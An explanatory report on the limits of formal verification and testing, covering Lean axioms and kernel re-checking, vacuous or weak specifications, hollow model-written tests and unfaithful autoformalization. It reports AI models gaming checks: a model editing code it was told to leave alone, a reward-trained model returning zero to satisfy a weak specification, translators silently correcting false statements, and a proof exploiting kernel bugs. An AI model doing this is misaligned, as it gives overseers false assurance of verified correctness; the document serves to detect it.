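A normal list contains at most three standard axioms, and anything else on it needs an explanation. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` treats related objects as equal once they are grouped into classes. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any nonempty collection.

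The most common extra entry comes from `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author postpone a proof.

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
#print axioms result   -- reports sorryAx
```

Lean prints a warning about `helper`, but `result` looks complete, and the editor can still show a double check mark beside it. The last line shows `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. According to Lean's list of standard axioms, `sorryAx` can be used to prove anything.

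An author can also add an axiom openly.

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
#print axioms result   -- reports shortcut
```

A proof that uses an added axiom builds without a warning, because authors sometimes have good reasons to add axioms. An engineer might assume that the pump's flow sensor never reads low and then prove that the software reacts in time. That proof is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about the sensor, which the report should state.

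The command `native_decide` is a subtler case. The example below proves the true statement that dividing 2²⁰ by 7 leaves a remainder of 4.

```
theorem result : 2 ^ 20 % 7 = 4 := by native_decide
#print axioms result   -- reports an axiom with "_native" in its name
```

With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer. This can be much faster than a calculation in the kernel, but the reader also has to trust the compiler and all the code that ran. For example, Lean lets programmers attach a faster implementation to a function, and if that implementation doesn't match the function's definition, `native_decide` can prove a false statement. Older versions of Lean report the axiom these proofs rely on as `Lean.trustCompiler`, according to an earlier edition of Lean's manual.

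In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Henrik Böving defends using the command for fast calculations when no third party can insert code. Kim Morrison points out that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't allow it. Disallowing it also seems a sensible default for safety documents, since the reader rarely knows who wrote all the code.

A problem may not show up in the list of axioms. A debugging option makes Lean skip the kernel's check, and the resulting theorem depends on no suspicious axiom. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with seven small files, six of which contain a trick. All seven build successfully, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another that 1 is prime. Sonny also re-checked the stored proofs with two programs, leanchecker and nanoda, and set nanoda to accept only the three standard axioms.

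| Trick | Build | List of axioms | leanchecker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Succeeds with a warning | Shows `sorryAx` | Accepts | Rejects |
| Added axiom | Succeeds | Shows the axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| Kernel check switched off | Succeeds | Shows nothing | Rejects | Rejects |
| Misleading symbol or definition (three files) | Succeeds | Shows nothing unusual | Accepts | Accepts |

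leanchecker accepts the first two files because their proofs are valid, given what they assume. A reviewer therefore needs both the list of axioms and a re-check. Neither exposes the three files in the last row, one of which gives the plus sign a new meaning. Their proofs are valid too, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice the trick.

### Re-checking a proof with other kernels

Re-checking proofs has become easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check`, which exports a project's proofs and runs them through leanchecker in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage harmful code can do. The `--paranoid` option also runs them through four other kernels and a hardened version of the official one.

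Checking a proof with several kernels is useful because any one of them may have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. It contained no placeholder, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Another programmer soon reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers released a fix an hour after his report, according to a passage from de Moura quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

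nanoda did not have the same bug. But the release notes from Lean (2026) add that Kumar built a proof that exploited this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time. Agreement between two kernels is therefore strong evidence against accidental errors, and somewhat weaker evidence against a deliberate attack.

One of the four new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof of correctness. Claude wrote the program and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Bugs in the compiler could also affect con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate it into the programming language Rust and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.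 When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. For most readers, a missing theorem or an undisclosed assumption is probably a bigger risk than a faulty kernel.

The size of AI-written proofs is also becoming a problem, because a reader who can't run the check has to trust someone who did. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the blog Xena to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current method of re-checking doesn't scale to the largest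 planned libraries, which may exceed a billion lines.

### Comparing a proof with an agreed statement

A re-check shows that a file proves something, but the reader also needs to know whether it proves the agreed statement. The Lean tool Comparator automates this check. The reader supplies a challenge file containing the statement and a placeholder for its proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. The reader also lists the permitted axioms and can require a second check by nanoda.

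A regulator's challenge for the pump might contain this theorem:

```
theorem stops_in_time :
    ∀ r : Reading, r.percent > 120 → offDelay r ≤ 2000 := sorry
```

The theorem to be proved is that for every reading above 120% of the set rate, the delay before the motor-off command is at most 2,000 milliseconds. The `sorry` here is harmless because it only marks where the manufacturer's proof belongs. If the manufacturer's language model changed the limit to 20,000 milliseconds to make the proof easier, Comparator would reject the solution.

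Axiom's *verify proof* does a similar job. If the agreed file defines a value as 5, for example, the solution must too. The tool also lets users name supporting theorems that may remain unproved, and it ignores errors and forbidden axioms in their proofs. A report that cites a successful result should therefore include the settings used.

These tools compare one formal text with another. Whether the regulator's challenge says what the regulator meant is a separate question.

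### OpenAI's releases in 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's model Astra found the arguments, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each argument.

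The release was fairly easy to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the ten main files contained no placeholders, added axioms or uses of `native_decide`. The placeholder `sorry` did appear elsewhere in the collection, but only in challenge files for Comparator, so a simple text search would have raised a false alarm. OpenAI also listed the exact name, file and axioms of twelve main theorems, so a mathematician who wanted to know what the model had proved could start with those formal statements instead of 249 pages of prose.

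The second release was much larger and less uniform. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same work.

According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. The kernel never checked the withdrawn arguments, so the withdrawals aren't evidence against it. They are also only weak evidence that the formally proved papers are more reliable, because all three go back to one mistake, roughly 400 papers had no Lean code, and OpenAI may have formalized the easier results first. However, the kernel would not have accepted the faulty step, because a proof that depends on the wrong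 sign doesn't follow from the rules of logic.

A paper's accompanying Lean code may not cover its main theorem. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, the claimed result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. It published the code it had, and Xena suspects that some of the formal proofs were unfinished at release.

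The description "checked in Lean" was thus wrong for more than half of the papers in the October release, and wrong about the main theorem in roughly one in eight of the papers with code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically tested the remaining proofs, though Xena had no reason to think they would fail.

### The case for formal proof, and its exact limit

Lean's developers argue that formal proof removes the need to trust the author. In his talk, de Moura says that people need to trust only the small kernel, not him or his automation, and that they can even write their own kernel. His best example is a theorem by Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who still had doubts about his own proof and in 2020 challenged the Lean community to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections and, de Moura says, without fully understanding the proof.

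Machine-checked proofs also help people who build on other people's work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. Nobody can personally check every result they need, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they respect. With a formal proof, they can rely on a result from an unknown author or a language model. This argument is strong, and it applies equally to an engineer who receives a proof from a supplier.

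However, the kernel certifies only a narrow claim. Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a successful check establishes the formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used". For the pump, the check shows that the motor-off theorem, exactly as written, follows from the listed axioms and the definitions in the file.

A machine-checked proof doesn't certify the prose proof that accompanies it. Autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language, can produce a valid formal proof that uses a different argument from the original. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find that the formal proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. A formal proof can be correct even when its written counterpart contains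 an error, so a reader who wants to reuse a step from the prose has to check that step separately.

The certificate also doesn't cover a product that differs from the formal model. Amazon Web Services uses a language called Cedar to decide who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, but customers use a version written in Rust. According to de Moura's talk, the engineers therefore run about 100 million random tests every night to compare the two. If the pump's proof is about a Lean model but the pump runs software written in another language, the manufacturer needs similar evidence that the two behave alike.

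## Specifications and tests that rule nothing out

A valid proof is worth little if no software could violate the theorem. The value of the pump's proof therefore depends on how much faulty pump software its specification excludes.

### Vacuous specifications

Computer scientists often write a specification as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, named after Tony Hoare, who introduced the idea in 1969. C is a program, P (the precondition) is a condition on its inputs, and Q (the postcondition) is a condition on its outputs. The triple holds if, whenever the input satisfies P and C finishes, the output satisfies Q.

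If P is always false, every program satisfies the triple, because there is no input for which the output has to be right. Every program also satisfies it if Q is always true, because no output can be wrong. A specification with either fault is called vacuous.

Both faults can look like ordinary engineering. The two examples below use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. The method takes a flow reading, as a percentage of the set rate, and returns the number of milliseconds before the software sends the motor-off command.

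```
method StopDelay(reading: int) returns (delay: nat)
  requires reading <= 110    // highest value the sensor can report
  requires reading > 120     // over-infusion
  ensures delay <= 2000
{ delay := 60000; }
```

This is the earlier case of the flow sensor that cannot read above 110%. No reading meets both preconditions, so Dafny accepts the method even though the method waits a full minute.

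```
method StopDelay(reading: int) returns (delay: nat)
  requires reading > 120
  ensures delay >= 0
{ delay := 60000; }
```

Here the precondition is fine, but the postcondition is true of every possible result because the type `nat` contains only whole numbers from 0 upward. Dafny therefore accepts the same one-minute wait.

A reviewer can show that a specification's preconditions can be satisfied by finding one input that meets them all, and that its postcondition rules something out by finding one output that breaks it.

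The definition of the triple leaves a third gap, because a program that never finishes never produces a wrong output. Dafny normally requires a proof that the program finishes, but an author can turn off this requirement with the annotation `decreases *`.

### Weak specifications

A weak specification rules something out, but not enough. If `delay` in the second example were an `int`, which can be negative, the line `delay >= 0` would rule out only negative delays.

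*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. A function should return a shortest list from a collection S. The specification a model wrote for it requires the result to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to belong to S. For S = {[1,2],[3]}, the right answer is [3]. The specification correctly rejects [1,2], which is too long, but permits [9], which isn't in S. The function was correct, so the verifier accepted it, but the verifier would also have accepted a function that returned [9].

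The pump's specification could be weak in a similar way. Suppose it states that every motor-off command the software sends comes within 2,000 milliseconds of a high reading. This rules out software that sends the command late, but software that never sends the command still meets the specification.

Models also write specifications that are too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes generated specifications that reject correct outputs, and others that accept wrong ones, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the task forbids them. An engineer is more likely to notice a specification that is too strict, because correct software will fail to verify against it.

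### How VerusEval checks a specification

VerusEval is a method for evaluating specifications that models write for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It compares the generated precondition P and postcondition Q with P₀ and Q₀, the precondition and postcondition of a reference specification for the same task. Verus tries to prove each of the following statements.

| Check | Statement | What a proof of it shows |
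|---|---|---|
| T₁ | P ≡ false | The specification allows no inputs |
| T₂ | Q ≡ true | The specification allows every output |
| L₁ | P₀ ⇒ P | It covers every input that the reference covers |
| L₂ | Q ⇒ Q₀ | It rules out every output that the reference rules out |
| L₃ | P ⇒ P₀ | It covers no additional inputs |
| L₄ | Q₀ ⇒ Q | It rules out no additional outputs |

T₁ and T₂ detect vacuous specifications without a reference. If L₁ and L₂ hold, the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference. If all four implications hold, the two are equivalent. In the shortest-list example, L₁, L₃ and L₄ hold. L₂ does not, because [9] satisfies the generated postcondition but not the reference one.

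A failed attempt to prove one of the implications doesn't show that the specifications differ, because the automatic solver may miss a proof that exists. L₂ and L₄ can also fail when the specifications are equivalent, because they compare the postconditions on all inputs, including those that the preconditions exclude. Suppose two pump specifications both require a reading above 120%, and their postconditions differ only for lower readings. The software has to do the same thing under both, but the comparison would fail. A counterexample such as [9] is much better evidence of a difference.

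For this reason, Wang and colleagues also built 11,641 input-output cases, about 15 per task. Some pair an input with its correct output, some pair an input with a wrong output that the specification should reject, and some contain an invalid input that the specification should exclude.

### What VerusEval found

Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 generated files for 762 tasks, using five models and four systems for writing verified code. Each file was supposed to contain a program, a specification and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 files, of which 7,081 contained the requested function. The researchers then ran three semantic checks to find vacuous specifications, failed input-output cases and failed comparisons with the reference.

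| Result | Accepted files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% |
| Flagged by at least one check | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| Not flagged, but at least one check incomplete | 296 | 4.2% |

The evidence was a counterexample or a proof that the specification was vacuous in 44.7% of the flagged files, and only a failed proof attempt in 55.0%. So about 24% of the accepted files had a demonstrated problem, and another 29% were suspect.

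Few specifications were completely vacuous. T₁ or T₂ flagged only 104 of the accepted files (1.5%). Weak specifications seem to be the larger danger, and searching for always-false preconditions and always-true postconditions won't find them.

However, many flagged specifications were not weak. Verus proved 1,599 of them at least as strong as the reference, and the comparison failed only in the other direction. For readers mainly concerned about specifications that rule out too little, the more relevant figure is 69.4%, the share of accepted specifications that Verus proved at least as strong as the reference.

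The input-output cases rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Another 67.1% passed every available case, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of these equivalent to the reference. To find out what the cases miss, Wang and colleagues took specifications known to be equivalent to the reference and altered them in known ways. The cases caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. They missed most of the others because no case tested the missing requirement separately. In the shortest-list example, the wrong output [9] would reveal the omission, but [1,2] would not, because the specification already rejects it for its length. Each wrong output should therefore break only one requirement.

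Even a small set of test cases can catch errors that a model misses. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), random testing found two incorrect specifications that a model acting as judge had approved.

VerusEval also shows why the share of accepted files is a poor way to rank systems. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But about one in eight AutoVerus specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with one in 250 for StarVerus. These rates may be out of date, since all the models in the study, which also included Llama 4 Maverick and models from DeepSeek and Qwen, are well behind the best current ones, but acceptance is a weak measure whichever model is used.

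### Errors in the reference specifications

Any comparison with a reference assumes that the reference is right. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for suspicious references, such as those where several models had independently written a stronger specification. They selected 61 of the 762 references and had two judges compare each one with its program, after which an expert settled the labels. The review found 36 candidate defects.

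| Defect | References |
|---|---|
| Leaves part of the program's behavior unconstrained | 20 |
| States a condition incorrectly, such as a range of values | 7 |
| Is vacuous | 6 |
| Omits a property that Verus specifications cannot express | 3 |

These 61 references were chosen because they looked suspicious, so 36 out of 61 does not estimate how common defects are. It does show that at least some benchmark scores depend on faulty references.

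In one task, a function returns the smallest number in an array. The reference omitted the requirement that the result be an element of the array, apparently because of a mistake in translating the task from Dafny. All 11 accepted files, from five models, included the requirement, and the comparison flagged them all as too strong. After Wang and colleagues added it to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent.

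When several models disagree with a reference in the same way, the reference is worth rechecking. It may still be correct, because the models could all have added the same unnecessary restriction.

### Verified Dafny programs that prove little

In Dafny, an author can leave out the postcondition, which has the same effect as writing one that is always true. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 164 programming problems ten times each, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

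The prompt, taken from the earlier study, probably explains much of this, because its example had no postcondition either. Most of the programs were also right, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Dafny had checked some things, such as whether the programs finish, but it had not proved that they give the right answers. A customer who read "99.1% formally verified" would probably assume it had proved that too.

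Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined requirement. This figure is less useful, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, and a separately defined requirement can itself be trivial.

Their own system requires the reference, but on two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still gave wrong results on hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests.

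Training can make the problem worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it when Dafny accepted its programs. The average reward on new problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1. Tan then read some of the answers. For a problem about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`. The reward depended on the written specification, and returning zero was the easiest way to satisfy it.

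Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept 1,149 after removing tasks that were poorly specified or too easy. On this set, the best average reward on new problems was 0.247. Part of the difference must come from the tasks being harder, so it doesn't measure how much of the original gain was not real improvement.

### Testing the specification before trusting it

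Models can write good specifications when something checks them. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave 110 working Dafny programs, with descriptions in ordinary language and a few tests, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models had to add the specifications and everything else needed for a proof, and could revise their work after errors. For 106 of the programs, the specification was logically equivalent to one written by an expert.

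Dafny tried to prove each test's expected result from the specification alone, without running the test or looking at the program's code. For the pump, a test might call the method with a reading of 130% and assert that the software sends a motor-off command. The weak specification that only limits the timing of commands would fail, because it doesn't require the software to send one. The contradictory precondition in the first example would fail too, because it requires a reading of at most 110%.

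Tests that should fail can reveal the opposite error, a specification that is too strong. One program searches a list for a value and may return any position where it occurs. In the list [3, 2, 1, 3], the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, so Dafny shouldn't be able to prove that a search for 3 returns 0. Faria and colleagues added that assertion as a test, and Dafny proved it from one of the generated specifications, which wrongly required the first position.

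This result is much better than VerusEval's, but the two are hard to compare because Faria and colleagues used newer models on fairly simple programs and gave the models both the code and the tests.

### When the model changes what it has to prove

A model that has to prove a given triple {P} C {Q} can make the task easier by changing P, C or Q, or by assuming what it should prove.

| Change | Example for the pump | Check |
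|---|---|---|
| Narrow the precondition | Cover only readings above 200% | Compare the preconditions with the originals |
| Loosen the postcondition | Drop the time limit | Look for each original postcondition |
| Edit the program | Remove a slow self-test that the real pump performs | Compare the code with the original |
| Assume the result | Add `assume delay <= 2000` | Search for assumptions and axioms |

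*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a case where a model was asked to add the annotations Dafny needed for a proof without changing the code. But the model also changed the line `b := a+1`, which sets the starting point of a loop, to `b := a`. A proof of the edited version does not verify the program that the customer will run.

Such edits are easy to miss because models usually write out the whole file again. DafnyPro detects them by removing the annotations from the new file with Dafny's parser and checking that the remaining code is identical to the original.

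*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) applies similar checks to the specification. The preconditions must match the original exactly. The model may add postconditions, since this only strengthens the result, but may not remove or weaken any. According to the paper, the scripts for an earlier benchmark, DafnyBench, were too lax to catch violations of these rules, so some of its published success rates may be too high.

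### Tests that check nothing

Far more software comes with tests than with proofs, and tests can be hollow in the same ways. A test normally supplies an input, runs the program and compares the result with an expected one. A test that omits the comparison passes even when the result is wrong, unless the program crashes.

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 14,320 test files that four models had written for Java functions. In 1,073 of them, the only check was `assertTrue(true)`, which can't fail. All 1,073 came from one test-writing tool, Panta, which used them as placeholders when it had no real test. A report that counted passing tests would include these files.

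Developers often measure tests by coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. A test can run every line without checking any result, so coverage can't reveal a missing check.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. A mutant is killed if the tests give a different outcome on it than on the original, and otherwise survives (*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, 2026). The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

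Suppose the pump's software decides whether to stop the motor with this function:

```
def should_stop(reading):
    return reading > 120
```

The table shows how three sets of tests perform on five mutants. The first set calls the function with a reading of 150 but doesn't check the answer. The other two check the answer for every reading listed.

| Mutant | 150, unchecked | 100 and 150 | 100, 120, 121 and 150 |
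|---|---|---|---|
| `reading >= 120` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `reading > 130` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `reading < 120` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Always stops | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Never stops | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Mutation score | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All three test sets have 100% coverage because the function has only one line. Only the mutation score distinguishes them, and the surviving mutants show which tests are missing. The second set has no test close to the limit of 120.

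A perfect score is sometimes impossible. If readings are always whole numbers, the mutant `reading >= 121` behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it.

The same method works on specifications. The verifier would accept pump software that never sends a motor-off command, which would show that the specification described earlier is too weak.

### Tests that restate the code

Mutation testing can miss serious errors because it treats the original program as correct. Suppose a programmer typed 210 instead of 120, and a model then wrote tests from the code alone. The tests might check that the pump keeps running at 200 and 210 and stops at 211 and 250. They would kill the corresponding five mutants and get a perfect score, even though they require the pump to keep running at twice the set rate.

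This is a realistic danger because developers usually give the model the code and ask for tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviews earlier evaluations of model-written tests. The code was the main input in all of them, and only one accounted for the possibility that the code contained a bug.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen generated 101,123 tests with 11 models for 318 Java methods. Each method had a version with a real bug and a corrected version, and the models wrote tests for both. When the models were given correct code, coverage and mutation scores helped predict which models' tests would catch later bugs. When they were given buggy code, coverage did not predict this reliably. Mutation testing could not be used on the buggy code because it requires tests that pass on the code as given, so it would discard the tests that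 expose the bug.

The expected results therefore have to come from somewhere other than the code. For the pump, an engineer could take the 120% limit from the safety requirement and write the tests for 120 and 121 before looking at the code. A model can do this too if it receives the requirement, and withholding the code would prevent it from copying the mistake.

### What model-written tests miss

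Shi and colleagues also measured what the tests checked in the roughly 72% of 14,320 test files that ran successfully and contained a real test. The tested functions were among the most complex 5% in a large sample of public Java code, and the models included GPT-5.4.

| What the tests should do | How often they did it |
|---|---|
| Try both true and false where an input allows them | About 93% |
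| Try an empty text or list | 38.8% |
| Try a missing value (null) | 34.8% |
| Try a negative number | 23.8% |
| Notice a changed return value | 84.2% |
| Notice a changed type of error | 62.5% |
| Notice changed contents in a returned object | 32.5% |
| Notice that error-handling code had been removed | 10.0% |

The first four figures are probably somewhat low, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs. The figure for returned objects comes from only 163 cases. But all four models tested normal operation fairly well and neglected unusual inputs and failures. Shi and colleagues note that tests written by people have the same bias.

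A pump's tests might not cover the code that stops the motor when the flow sensor sends no reading. An engineer can check by deleting that code and running the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them covers a failed sensor.

Better instructions help with some of these gaps. When GPT-5.4 had to plan its tests before writing them, the share of missing-value cases it covered rose from 33% to 66%, but its tests for error handling hardly improved. Even after GPT-5.4 revised its tests using a list of surviving mutants, the tests detected the removal of error-handling code only 13% of the time.

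## Whether a formal statement means what the text says

A specification can rule out many faulty versions of the pump software and still state a different requirement from the one in the report. Engineers write requirements in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formal statements before a verifier can use them. In autoformalization, a language model usually does the translation. A translation is faithful if the formal statement means the same as its source.

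Checking a proof doesn't test whether the formal statement means what the text says. *ProofGate* audits 635 AI-written Lean proofs for miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems. All 635 passed the kernel-level check, but on one of the test sets, a program that compares the similarity of two texts scored 15.2% of the items as misaligned with their ordinary-language text. This is a rough measure, although experts had arrived at a similar rate.

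People mistranslate too. *Ground False* re-examines 367 Lean statements from ProofNet, a benchmark based on mathematics textbooks. Of these widely used reference answers, 104 were mathematically false and another 100 were not false but still unfaithful, so more than half did not mean what the textbook said.

### One sentence, two requirements

According to the pump report, the pump "stops within 2 seconds of detecting over-infusion". A translator could turn this into either of the following statements, with times in milliseconds.

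```
from_detection : ∀ e : OverInfusion, e.stopped ≤ e.detected + 2000
from_onset     : ∀ e : OverInfusion, e.stopped ≤ e.onset + 2000
```

Lean accepts both `from_onset` and `from_detection` as well-formed. Suppose the flow sensor averages its readings and takes 10 seconds to detect over-infusion. A pump that stops 2 seconds after detection satisfies `from_detection`, but the patient has received too much drug for 12 seconds, six times as long as `from_onset` allows.

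The faithful translation is `from_detection`, because the sentence uses the word "detecting". If the manufacturer's safety engineers had meant the limit to run from the onset, the sentence would be wrong, and a faithful translation would repeat the mistake.

A sentence can have several faithful translations. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that they may differ in names, structure or level of abstraction. These differences are harmless, but sometimes the source itself is ambiguous. In *Erdős Problem 288*, Rao (2025) was translating a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which ends with the remark that a claim may also hold for "any k intervals". Rao had to ask other Lean users whether this meant some k or every k. In the pump report, "detecting" could mean the first high reading or the moment when the software confirms it after several more.

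### Three ways a translation can fail

A translator's failure to produce usable Lean is easy to notice. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three failures that are harder to notice.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction | A valid statement becomes a false one | The source says that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 for the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1. The translation requires only that abc = 1, and then 1, −1 and −1 are a counterexample |
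| Silent correction | An invalid statement becomes a true one | "2 × 54 = 118" becomes 2 × 54 = 108 |
| Semantic drift | A valid statement stays true, or an invalid one stays false, but the meaning changes | A valid statement about geometry becomes 0 = 0 |

Error induction is usually noticed, because the proof attempt fails and somebody investigates. Silent correction is worse for a safety document because it hides the errors that formalization is meant to find. Suppose the pump report says that all runs met the 2-second limit and that the slowest took 2.31 seconds. If the translator writes 1.31 instead of 2.31, Lean will prove the claim and the reader will never learn of the contradiction.

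### How FaithformBench counts failures

Cornish and colleagues wanted to measure these failures without paying experts to write a correct translation of every sentence. They proceeded in four steps.

1. They took 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems that experts had found free of errors, and used a language model to split them into 12,784 separate reasoning steps.
2. GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step so that it became false, for example by altering a sign or a bound. This gave every valid step an invalid twin.
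3. The model under test translated all 25,568 steps into Lean.
4. A prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each translated statement and also its negation. A proof of the negation refutes the statement.

If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has silently corrected the error in that step. If the prover can neither prove nor refute the translation, the case doesn't count as a failure.

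The results combine into a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations:

UFLB = ½FNR + ½FPR + AFFR.

FNR is the share of valid steps whose translations the prover refuted, FPR is the share of invalid steps whose translations it proved, and AFFR is the share of all steps for which the translator produced no usable Lean. (FPR has a special meaning here. It counts bad steps that came out looking good, not good items that a detector flagged.)

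Suppose a translator handles 1,000 valid steps and their 1,000 twins. The prover refutes 50 translations of valid steps and proves 300 translations of invalid ones, and the translator produces nothing usable in 240 of the 2,000 cases. FNR is then 5%, FPR is 30% and AFFR is 12%, so

UFLB = 2.5% + 15% + 12% = 29.5%.

At least 590 of the 2,000 translations were unfaithful.

A weak prover lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The bound does depend on the altered steps being false. Three language models classified 97.8% of the alterations as effective, and when Cornish and colleagues excluded the rest, no score changed by more than 0.01. They also repeated the test of the specialized translators with alterations made by fixed rules instead of a language model, and the translators' ranking stayed the same.

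The method can't detect semantic drift. A translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score despite discarding their content. Either reading of the pump requirement would also pass if the pump satisfied both. A low UFLB is therefore only weak evidence in a translator's favor, though a high one is strong evidence against it.

### Translators that repair mistakes

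Cornish and colleagues tested Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, four small models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean. All four often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best at translating valid steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Its training probably explains both results, because developers train such models to produce statements that a prover can prove.

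Four general-purpose models (Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) made fewer silent corrections. They are much larger, and their prompt included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors and examples of false statements translated as written. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models would be as reliable without that instruction. Even with the instruction, they sometimes translated a false step into a provable statement.

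| Translator | False step | How the translation became provable |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45) | Kimina made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is vacuous |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus used whole-number division, which rounds both sides down to 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | A line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 left out the segment and wrote 12 = 12 |
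| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change equals the amount paid plus the total cost | Claude added the false equation as an assumption |

The rounding error could easily occur in engineering. If a specification stores the pump's delay as a whole number of milliseconds and requires `delay / 1000 ≤ 2`, a delay of 2,999 milliseconds passes, because Lean rounds 2.999 down to 2.

These repairs need not be attempts to get an easier proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* examined whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation when they write both. It found no evidence that they did so systematically on 303 logic problems. This is compatible with the FaithformBench result, because FaithformBench planted errors in its source text, and a model can correct errors by default.

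### Why logical equivalence is too coarse a test

When a trusted formal version of a statement already exists, one can check a new translation by asking Lean to prove that the two imply each other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq* that this test can accept translations that mean something different. For example, Lean can prove that "5 is prime" is equivalent to "√2 is irrational".

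```
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

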